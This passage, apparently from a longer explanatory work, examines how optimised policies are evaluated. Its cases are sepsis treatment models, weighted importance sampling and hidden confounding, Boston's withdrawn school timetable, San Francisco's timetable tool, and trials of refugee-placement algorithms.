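Here $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of choosing action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R_i$ is the reward for patient $i$. Researchers still use this version, called weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to score a newer sepsis model on 6,928 patients.

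The method works badly for long sequences of decisions. Suppose doctors match the policy half the time at each of ten steps. The share of patients who follow it throughout is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

or about 1 in 1,000. A database of 4,000 patients would contain about four of them. If one of the four died, the estimated death rate would be 25%, and if none did, it would be zero.

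In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the problem on a similar system built from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were co-authors. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients were unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action left only 167 usable patients.

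Komorowski and colleagues had tried to soften this all-or-nothing matching. In scoring, they assumed that the AI Clinician chooses its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so every patient keeps some weight, though it can be tiny. Suppose the policy spreads that 1% evenly over the other 24 actions, and doctors choose the recommended action half the time and a particular alternative a tenth of the time. A patient who received the alternative at one step then gets about 1/475 of the weight of one who received the recommended action.

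### When sicker patients get more of the drug

More patients would make the estimates less noisy but wouldn't correct for what the record leaves out. In this invented example, a drug reduces deaths among both very sick and less sick patients, and doctors give it mostly to the very sick.

| | Very sick | Less sick | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 33 of 100 die (33%) |
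| No drug | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

An analyst who can see how sick each patient was would compare treated and untreated patients within each column, and predict that 22.5% of patients would die if everyone received the drug and 30% if nobody did. An analyst without that information has only the last column, where the drug appears to almost double the death rate. An optimiser working from the same record would stop giving the drug. This is *hidden confounding*, which occurs when something missing from the record affects both the treatment and the outcome. Adding more records with the same gap would not correct the mistake.

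The AI Clinician's data did include measures of severity, which should remove much of this bias. But doctors also respond to things they see at the bedside and don't record, and sorting patients into a limited number of states discards some of what they do record. To test how much the sorting matters, Gottesman and colleagues divided patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Most of the recommendations therefore depended on the random starting point.

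### Rarely tried doses

Gottesman and colleagues also noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment with poor outcomes, and because almost none had gone untreated, there was little evidence against withholding treatment.

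Chance can also make a dose look better than it is. Suppose half the patients in some state die whatever dose they get, and only five of them received a certain unusual dose. There is a 19% chance that at most one of the five died, which would make the dose look excellent. If each of 750 states had one such dose, about 140 would look this good by luck alone, and an optimiser would choose many of them.

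Komorowski and colleagues had guarded against this by restricting the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often and excluding transitions seen fewer than five times. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), their reply to critics, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This helps show how far the policy departs from the data, but it isn't very reassuring, because the training records contain about 260 decisions per state on average, and 5% of that is about 13 decisions. In the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended action.

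Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), again including three of the AI Clinician's creators, wrote in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records is likely to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The more a policy differs from past practice, the fewer patients in the records were treated as it recommends, which leaves less evidence for judging it.

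### Trivial policies that score well

A sound method for scoring policies should give obviously bad policies low scores. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Under one form of weighted importance sampling, it appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. The weighting had kept only the patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were healthier to begin with.

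They also tested the kind of graph behind the AI Clinician's mortality result, which plots deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the recommended dose. The graph was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero, for their learned policy, but also for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. For the no-treatment policy, the gap is simply the dose the patient received, so the graph shows only that sicker patients get more drug and die more often. The other policies produce similar graphs because most of the dose levels are tiny compared with the largest. The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is therefore weak evidence that matching helped them.

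In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. A zero-drug policy had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues built. Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued that the scoring is unfair to doctors, because a patient who dies despite good care counts fully against the doctors but hardly affects the new policy's score if that policy recommended something else.

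Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug score came from the healthiest patients but denied that the AI Clinician's score had been raised in the same way. If it had, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a zero-drug policy, but not that its score is right. The doses came from the simulator, and reweighting was used only to score the 500 finished policies and choose among them, so it could have inflated the score without pushing the doses towards zero.

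Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single example proves little. They added that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for over ten hours, probably for reasons outside the data. The objection is fair, but the point about the doctors also illustrates hidden confounding, since an optimiser learns from such decisions without data on the reasons for them.

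Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger case on two other points. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy rewarded for restoring blood pressure, but trials have found that improving such short-term measures can fail to improve survival or even worsen it. They had also asked for evidence that the simulator fitted the data. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated the doctors' own decisions, 22.47% of patients died, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5%. A good simulator should pass this test, as with simulating the current tax code, but passing gives little evidence that it is accurate for doses that doctors rarely gave.

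Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician wasn't ready to treat patients. Its advice differed from usual care in favouring less fluid and earlier vasopressors. A large trial has since compared that approach with more fluid and later vasopressors. Clinicians who commented on the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted nearly identical outcomes and no difference in deaths at 90 days. The trial gave everyone in a group the same strategy, so doses tailored to each patient might still help, but the result makes a halving of deaths even harder to believe.

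A welfare office could use the critics' checks before any trial. It could count how many claimants had caseworkers who followed the proposed policy from start to finish, then score a policy of helping nobody. If that policy scored highest, the office would have good reason to distrust the other policies' scores too.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked a simpler question about when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. These patients usually receive another vasopressor, norepinephrine, first, and there is little trial evidence on when to add vasopressin. The learned rule is used to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait.

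The team derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, in three databases. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin while patients were receiving less norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. At any given hour, patients whose care agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. With that reduction in odds, a 40% risk of death would fall to about 35%, a far more believable gain than the AI Clinician's.

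To make the rule readable, Kalimouttou and colleagues used *Shapley values*, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the blood lactate level. Doctors already consider all four, so the rule doesn't seem to depend on something irrelevant, the way the pandemic planner depended on the date. But this list is much less informative than the one-line formula for the common fund. It gives no thresholds, so a doctor can't use it to work out what the rule would recommend for a particular patient.

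The three simple rules that the team compared with the learned rule did worse than the doctors. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABC'S of AI* that these rules were weak comparisons, so their results don't show that the learned rule's complexity is necessary. One started vasopressin only when norepinephrine reached 0.7, though guidelines suggest considering it from about 0.25. If starting it at 0.25 worked as well as the learned rule, hospitals could do that instead.

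### How well the OVISS result survives checking

Testing in other hospitals protects well against a rule that fits only the quirks of one, but not against confounding that all the hospitals share. For example, a team that starts vasopressin promptly may also be quick to give antibiotics, which the model didn't include. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention.

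They calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, a measure called the *E-value*, and got 1.46. A factor that made care 1.46 times as likely to agree with the rule, and death 1.46 times less likely, could explain the whole association. At the weaker end of their confidence interval, the E-value is only about 1.27. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

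The team ran two more tests for false positives. In the first, they scored an arbitrary policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. It showed no benefit, so this analysis passed a test that the U-shaped graphs had failed. The second test checked whether agreement with the rule predicted if deaths fell in odd- or even-numbered time blocks. It didn't, but this is weak reassurance because hidden differences in severity wouldn't predict that either.

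The result was also sensitive to choices in the analysis, losing statistical significance when the team used two-hour time steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or put somewhat less weight on later outcomes. The sensitivity to step length is a bad sign by the standard of a robustness audit, because step length corresponds to nothing in a patient's body. However, an effect can lose significance without being zero.

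Murray and colleagues also raise a problem with the objective. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death but added a point whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, so over a long stay many small reductions could outweigh a death. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so the reward favoured recommending it widely whether or not it saved lives. This may help explain the figure of 87%, but it can't explain the lower mortality, which Kalimouttou and colleagues measured separately.

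Murray and colleagues also found that the benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. In a pooled analysis of trials, the estimated risk of death was 5% lower with vasopressin and similar drugs, with a range from 13% lower to 4% higher. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the OVISS figure is equivalent to a risk about 12% lower, which is within that range but near its optimistic end. The trials didn't test the rule's timing. On balance, earlier vasopressin is a reasonable idea to test, but the evidence for this particular rule is much weaker.

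### Whether a trial has tested it

There is no sign that a randomised trial of the OVISS rule had begun by early December 2026. The team planned to try the model in real clinical settings before offering it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

A trial that began before OVISS appeared tests the general idea of starting earlier. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between adding vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the trial's register entry, lists the trial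 as no longer recruiting and gives 31 July 2026 as the completion date for the main data. No results had appeared by early December.

With its planned 2,050 patients, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 33% to 27.6%. An effect the size of the OVISS estimate would lower the rate only to about 28.5%, so the trial could easily miss it. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support starting vasopressin early, but it wouldn't show that hospitals need a learned rule to decide when. Showing that would require a trial comparing the OVISS rule with a fixed low threshold.

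## Boston's optimised school timetable

In December 2017 Boston's public schools announced a new timetable that an optimisation algorithm had found, and withdrew it about two weeks later after parents protested. Parents could see at once when their children's schools would start and end. The dispute was about which consequences should count, whereas the difficulty with sepsis was predicting what a new policy would do to patients.

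### Why start times depend on buses

About half of Boston's 55,000 students ride a yellow bus to one of 125 schools, according to *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019) by INFORMS, an association for operations research (the mathematics of planning). One bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times, so the best time for one school depends on the times of the others. If each school could start at any quarter-hour from 7:15 to 9:30, there would be ten options per school and $10^{125}$ possible timetables.

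Planning the routes by hand took ten people more than 3,000 hours. The district held a competition for a better method, and a team from MIT won it in 2017. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe their algorithm in *From School Buses to Start Times*. It first assigns students to stops within walking distance and links each school's stops into bus trips. It does this several times per school, producing some plans with a few long trips and others with more, shorter ones. Then it chooses one plan for each school, considering all the schools together, so that the city needs as few buses as possible.

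Picking the plans together matters because the plan that uses the fewest buses for one school can require more buses across the city. Suppose school A starts at 7:30 and uses four buses. School B starts at 8:30, and its first stops are a 15-minute drive from A. B needs either three trips of 55 minutes or four of 35 minutes. Three trips would use fewer buses for B alone, but they have to begin at 7:35, before any bus from A can get there, so the two schools need seven buses. The four shorter trips begin at 7:55, so A's buses can run them too, and four buses are enough. In simulated districts, having two plans per school to choose from instead of one improved the result by 20%.

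To choose start times as well, the team needed a quick estimate of what any timetable would cost in buses. They gave each pair of trips a cost based on the time $\Delta$ between the end of one and the beginning of the other:

$$c=-\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{T}\Big)\;\text{ if one bus can run both trips and }\Delta<T,\qquad c=0\;\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $T$ is the longest gap that still makes the pairing worthwhile. The lowest cost, −1, means the bus can begin its second trip immediately. The team added up these costs for every pair of schools, included a term that spreads out start times, and added the district's other aims, each with a weight for officials to set.

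The search starts from a timetable, moves one school (or a few) to the best time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until no such move helps. The team ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. This method doesn't guarantee the best possible timetable, but it came close in tests on simulated districts.

### What the plan would have changed

The district drew four main aims from consultations that began in 2016. It wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and bus savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these aims equitably. The first aim is based on medical evidence that teenagers' body clocks keep them from falling asleep early, and researchers have linked early school starts to worse grades, depression and car accidents.

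| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

The first two rows come from Bertsimas and colleagues, and the others are district figures reported by the broadcaster GBH (2017). The plan gave new times to 84% of schools, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The median change was one hour, and some schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Estimates of the yearly saving range from $12 million (Delarue's summary of a later paper) to "up to $18 million" (Bertsimas and colleagues).

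Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost. This surprising result was useful because districts that plan routes by hand find it very hard to work out what new start times would cost, and many keep the old ones for that reason.

### The vote and the withdrawal

The School Committee, the city's school board, approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and within days the district published the times schools would adopt the following September. On 13 December hundreds of parents packed a committee meeting, where one sign read "Families over algorithms". *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes some 80 people testifying against the schedule, a letter from five city councillors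 and a petition with over 8,000 signatures.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that by 15 December the district was reconsidering the plan. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped it for the coming year. In his letter (*Read Boston superintendent’s letter*, 2017), he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### What the objective left out

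Some elementary schools would have finished at 1:15 or 1:55, hours before most parents leave work. Families expected to pay for more after-school care, and some with several children faced three different bus schedules. Older students worried about their jobs and after-school activities. The four aims covered none of this, although the district had heard about some of it. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), slides for a committee meeting that November, lists more before- and after-school care among the needs people had raised.

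The cost of childcare could have been about as large as the savings. Suppose a child who finishes school two hours earlier needs two hours of paid care on 180 days a year, at an invented price of $5 an hour. That is $1,800 per child, so a saving of $12 million would cover care for about 6,700 children, or one in eight of the district's students. Some of these families would have needed less care in the morning, so the net cost might be smaller. To find out, an analyst would have to ask families which hours of care they pay for.

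The district surveyed 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff, who rated possible start times from 1 to 7. Because some people rate everything high and others everything low, the analysts rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite scored 0. This removed information about how much people cared. Two parents who both liked 8:30 most and 7:15 least got the same scores for those times, even if one had rated them 5 and 4 and the other had rated them 7 and 1 because she would lose her job if school started at 7:15.

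The district then stopped optimising this score because parents at every school disagreed with each other, and a small rise in average satisfaction could require dozens of extra buses. In its slides, the district noted that at one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. That would be true at almost any large school, even if some times were more popular than others. In the same survey, 8:00 to 8:30 was the most popular range.

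The very early elementary starts probably came from a gap in the objective. A school day of 6 hours and 40 minutes that begins at 9:30 ends at 4:10, the kind of late finish the district wanted to eliminate. Any start up to 9:20 avoids this, so a 7:15 start meets the aim as well as an 8:30 start. None of the four main aims penalised starting young children too early, so the optimiser could choose whichever time saved more buses.

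Other complaints were about how the district made the change. Parents learned their own school's time only nine months before it was due to take effect. Many had agreed that teenagers should start later, but not that a six-year-old should start at 7:15. Roy Karp, whose daughter was new to the city's schools, told WBUR (2017) that the plan was a "fait accompli". On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but no way to get an individual school's time changed. The district also told the committee that it had engaged about 20,000 people, a total that appears to include more than 10,000 website views.

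The algorithm could have accounted for many of the complaints about family schedules. The team had explored a penalty for moving schools away from their current times, which can take any mathematical form. If the penalty is the square of the change in hours, moving one school by two hours adds 4 and moving two schools by one hour each adds 2, so the search favours small changes over drastic ones. Penalties on pairs of schools could likewise keep start times similar where many siblings attend different schools. But officials would still have had to decide how much money, or how many later high-school starts, to give up in exchange.

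### Why the city kept the bus routes

The district kept using the same team's bus routes. The algorithm's plan used 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. To smooth the transition, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. By 2019 staff were running the algorithm for a third year and adjusting its schedule by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty (2019).

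The same researchers produced the routing and the timetable, using much of the same mathematics, so the quality of the optimisation can't explain why the district kept only the routing. The routing objective covered most of what people wanted from a bus route. The algorithm limited how far students walked and how long they rode, and the district wanted fewer buses. A new timetable affected working hours, sleep and childcare, and the algorithm had no data on most of these.

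By the definitions used for the earlier cases, the timetable was part discovery and part artifact. Boston could start its high schools later without paying for more buses, but the timetable scored so well partly because its objective left out much of the burden the change would place on families. This error would remain even if the timetable's predictions of start times and bus savings were perfectly accurate. Testing the timetable on a held-out model would not have revealed the error either, if that model used the same objective.

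The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) took a different view, calling the case "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing could solve. On this view, any timetable that redistributes good start times will anger the people who lose them. A second search that included the missing costs could have helped to decide between the two explanations. If missing costs were the main problem, the new timetable should keep most of the benefits and provoke much less opposition, whereas opposition should stay strong if the problem was redistribution. Goodman suggests giving more weight to stability, but expects that this would have reduced equity. Boston abandoned the project without trying a revised timetable on the public.

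### Whom the old timetable favoured

Defenders of the plan argued that the old timetable was itself unfair and that it had served most of the protesters well. There is good evidence for the first claim. A 1990 policy put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were supposed to swap times every five years, but the city never made the swaps. By 2017, elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time, and poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

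Some evidence supports the second claim too. MIT team members noticed that most critics at the December meeting came from wealthier areas, and GBH described the audience as mostly white. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." But a public meeting is a poor sample of opinion, because parents who work evenings or can't find a babysitter are less likely to attend.

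Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, also opposed the plan. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* argued that parents of colour are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours and less able to pay for childcare. It added that over two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students would start before 8:00 or after 9:00, the times families liked least.

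That seems to contradict the district's analysis, in which about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students, the best-served group, started in that hour. Both can be true because the district's figure covers students of all ages. Teenagers probably moved into the popular hour while younger children moved out of it.

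Whether the plan was fairer to elementary families depends on how much harder an early start is for some of them than for others. Suppose it causes a white family one unit of hardship on average and a Black family $k$ units, and take "just under half" to mean 48%. The gap in average hardship between the groups is then

$$0.31k-0.10\;\text{ under the old timetable,}\qquad 0.48k-0.48\;\text{ under the plan}$$

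The plan narrows the gap if $k$ is below about 2.2 and widens it if $k$ is higher. Late starts and the benefits to teenagers would need their own terms. Bertsimas and colleagues describe one equity measure, the squared difference between two groups' average costs, that would show this effect only if the costs reflected families' circumstances. The measure also falls to zero when both groups are equally badly off.

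Nobody had measured anything like $k$. Fewer people answered the survey at schools with many disadvantaged students, and Bertsimas and colleagues say it remained unclear whether families with different incomes wanted different times for their younger children. Some protesters were therefore probably defending an advantage, but that can't refute the objection from civil rights groups. Those groups still supported later high-school starts after the withdrawal, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*.

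### Thousands of options in San Francisco

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own timetable. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

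The researchers changed their method because of what had happened in Boston. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They then generated a few thousand affordable timetables and put them in an online spreadsheet. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, officials could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best remaining options without asking the researchers to run anything. The team concluded that better interactive tools were a better investment than faster algorithms. If each question to the researchers takes a week to answer, twenty questions take nearly five months, however fast the computer is.

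A large set of good options lets officials use knowledge that nobody has put into the objective. Suppose 1,000 timetables cost almost the same but vary, independently and with a normal distribution, in how well they suit working parents. The best of them for parents will on average be 3.24 standard deviations better than one chosen at random. The overestimate from searching 1,000 equally good policies is the same size, but here the gain is real if officials can judge accurately what suits parents. If they are guessing, much of the apparent gain will be luck. The timetables also have to differ, because near-copies would give officials little choice.

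By April 2021 officials had chosen a timetable with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools finished at the same time so that their teachers could train together. All 133 schools adopted the timetable that August, and the district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a majority of the elementary-school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes.

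The approval was lukewarm. *Surprise?* (2023), a research poster on the survey, reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. The average was 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, so the city couldn't keep its old timetable. Schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, and many families would have to rearrange their days anyway when classrooms reopened. The city's success therefore can't show how much the spreadsheet contributed. A fairer test would give the same tool to a district free to keep its current times.

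Officials also can't use the spreadsheet to correct for problems they don't know about. The district could find such problems with little effort by asking the least satisfied families how the new times affect them, and it could add the answers as constraints before its next change.

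## Trying an unverified policy in stages

Boston and San Francisco each set out to change their school timetables citywide in one step. A government that doubts a surprising policy can instead try it on a few people first and decide about everyone else later. This takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if the results could change the decision.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a policy will either gain 10 or lose 12, with equal chance, and doing nothing is worth 0. Adopting it at once is worth

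$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 12=-1$$

so a government that has to decide today should refuse. A pilot that costs 1 and reveals the truth lets the government adopt the policy only if it is good:

$$\tfrac12\times 10+\tfrac12\times 0-1=4$$

Real pilots can give wrong results. If this one misses half of the bad policies, the government adopts a bad policy a quarter of the time, and the pilot is worth $5-\tfrac14\times12-1=1$. More generally, a pilot that misses a share $m$ of bad policies and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of good ones is worth $4-6m-5f$. Even a pilot that never rejects a good policy is worth nothing if it misses two-thirds of the bad ones.

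Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this kind of reasoning in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as felling an old forest. They showed that an analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will commit too readily, because she ignores what she could learn by waiting. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an *option value*.

The option value depends on how hard the policy is to reverse. If the government could adopt the policy, discover early that it was failing and cancel it with a loss of 2 instead of 12, adopting at once would be worth 4, as much as the perfect pilot. The example also leaves out what people lose by going without a good policy while the pilot runs.

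### Predicted gains from placing refugees

Switzerland assigns most new refugees to one of its 26 cantons without asking where they want to live. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed an algorithm for choosing where to place refugees. The algorithm uses past records to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns people to maximise total predicted employment within each location's capacity.

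Bansak and colleagues predicted that third-year employment among refugees who arrived in Switzerland in 2013 would have risen from 15% to 26%. For the United States, they predicted an improvement of about 40%. No refugee had yet been placed this way, and the team had scored the placements with the same models that chose them, so the optimiser's curse could have inflated the predicted gains.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin tested how misleading such scores can be. They created artificial refugee data that resembled the 2018 study's, except that no placement policy could do better than random assignment. The 2018 method still estimated gains of around 60%. The researchers also surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two had scored the policies with a predictive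 model.

A common defence is to choose placements with a model trained on half of the records and score them with a model trained on the other half, but this doesn't remove errors that both models share. Suppose a canton's past refugees mostly spoke French and half of them found work. A model trained on few speakers of other languages may predict a 50% chance for a Dari speaker whose real chance is 20%, and the second model will probably make the same mistake because its records are similar.

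In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded by estimating the American gains in other ways. One was the weighting method from the sepsis research, which relies on the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Another combined this weighting with the model's predictions.

| Method | Gain in original data, in percentage points | Gain in newer data, in percentage points |
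|---|---|---|
| Model only | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Weighting only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Weighting and model | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Bansak and colleagues also tried merging small locations, which gave higher estimates on the original data. They conclude that the optimiser's curse did not produce the 2018 gains. The table is consistent with that, but most intervals are also consistent with no gain. Weighting works better here than for sepsis because each refugee's placement is a single decision, so the weights don't multiply. But weighting still leaves too few matching refugees to settle the question.

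### The Swiss trial

The Swiss government agreed to test the algorithm. When the Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind it, announced the pilot, Kirk Bansak said it was important to test and refine the algorithm before using it on a large scale. The trial placed its first refugees in January 2020. Before the results appeared in September 2026, the minister responsible for asylum cited the university's prediction of a "significant increase in the employment rate", according to AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023).

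*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 cases, each a family or an individual. A computer randomly chose half of them to receive the algorithm's recommended canton. The other half received a canton drawn at random under the usual quotas, to imitate the existing procedure. Placement officers saw every recommendation in the same format and could override it, but neither they nor the refugees knew where it came from.

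The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton and for the main nationalities. The algorithm could therefore raise employment only by changing which people went to which canton, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

| Outcome | Usual procedure | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years, all cases | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
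| The same, for cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Adults employed in month 36 | 44.8% | 4.6 | 0.8 to 8.5 |

The last row is the closest comparison with the 2018 prediction of 11 points, so the algorithm achieved a little under half of the predicted gain. The optimiser's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the task in the trial was also harder. The 2018 calculation had no nationality quotas, so it could send people to places where others from their country were doing well. It also placed a whole year's arrivals together, while the algorithm in the trial had to place each case without information about later arrivals.

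A fairer check compares the measured gain with the gain the model predicted for the placements it produced under these rules. For 2022 and 2023, the model predicted 3.0 points and the measured gain was 3.9. For 2020 and 2021, it also predicted a gain, but the trial detected none. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which disrupted hotels, restaurants and other businesses where refugees often find their first jobs. In those years, refugees sent to the model's top-ranked cantons did little better than those sent to cantons ranked somewhat lower.

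This explanation is plausible, and the team had warned of the risk before seeing any results, but they hadn't planned the comparison between periods or the measure at month 36. The planned main result only just excludes zero, and the equivalent estimate per adult does not. However, the blinding was strict and the outcomes came from government registers. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm helps, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps.

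The exact size of the gain matters less because the algorithm is cheap to run. Bansak and colleagues assume an operating cost of 50 Swiss francs per adult and value each extra month of employment at 1,950 francs to public budgets. At those figures, less than one extra day of employment per adult would cover the operating cost, and the estimated gain is 0.7 months. This calculation excludes development costs.

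It also leaves out harms that employment records don't show. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, studied the same algorithm in the Netherlands and found that refugees and reception officers were less able to contest decisions. They want its use reconsidered until this problem is addressed. The Swiss trial couldn't measure such a loss, because refugees in both groups had almost no say. Swiss officers followed about 97% of recommendations in both groups, including those drawn at random.

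### Four stages

Refugee placement went from predictions to a randomised trial. A fuller sequence adds one stage before the trial and two after it. The conditions in this table are invented examples.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the algorithm makes recommendations, but officers don't see them | Missing data, impossible recommendations, uneven workloads | No canton would receive over 20% more people than usual in any month |
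| Small randomised trial | The average effect on participants | Employment at month 36 is higher, with an interval above zero |
| Stepped expansion: cantons join in random order | Effects on other people, and results under ordinary staff | Employment doesn't fall among refugees placed the old way |
| Full adoption, except for a small random comparison group | Whether the benefit lasts as conditions change | The gain stays above an agreed minimum |

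A shadow run requires few resources and can expose gaps in the objective. In *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, Bansak and Paulson (2020) tested the rule used in the Swiss pilot on past data and found that it sent refugees to each location in bursts, which would overload local services at some times and leave them idle at others. A second version kept arrivals almost perfectly even, with only a small loss in predicted employment.

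But a shadow run gives little evidence about whether the recommendations work. In the Swiss trial, 8.5% of cases in the comparison group happened to go to the canton that the algorithm would have chosen. A shadow run with 1,000 cases would therefore produce about 85 matches. The employment rate among 85 people has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the effect.

The size of the randomised trial should depend on the smallest gain that would justify the policy, which may be well below the predicted gain. If 45% of people find work without the algorithm, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gain, and about 1,550 for a 5-point gain. The Swiss trial had about 1,000 cases per group, a number the researchers and the government agreed on without a formal calculation. It therefore had roughly a 40% chance of missing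 a real 5-point gain.

### Stopping rules

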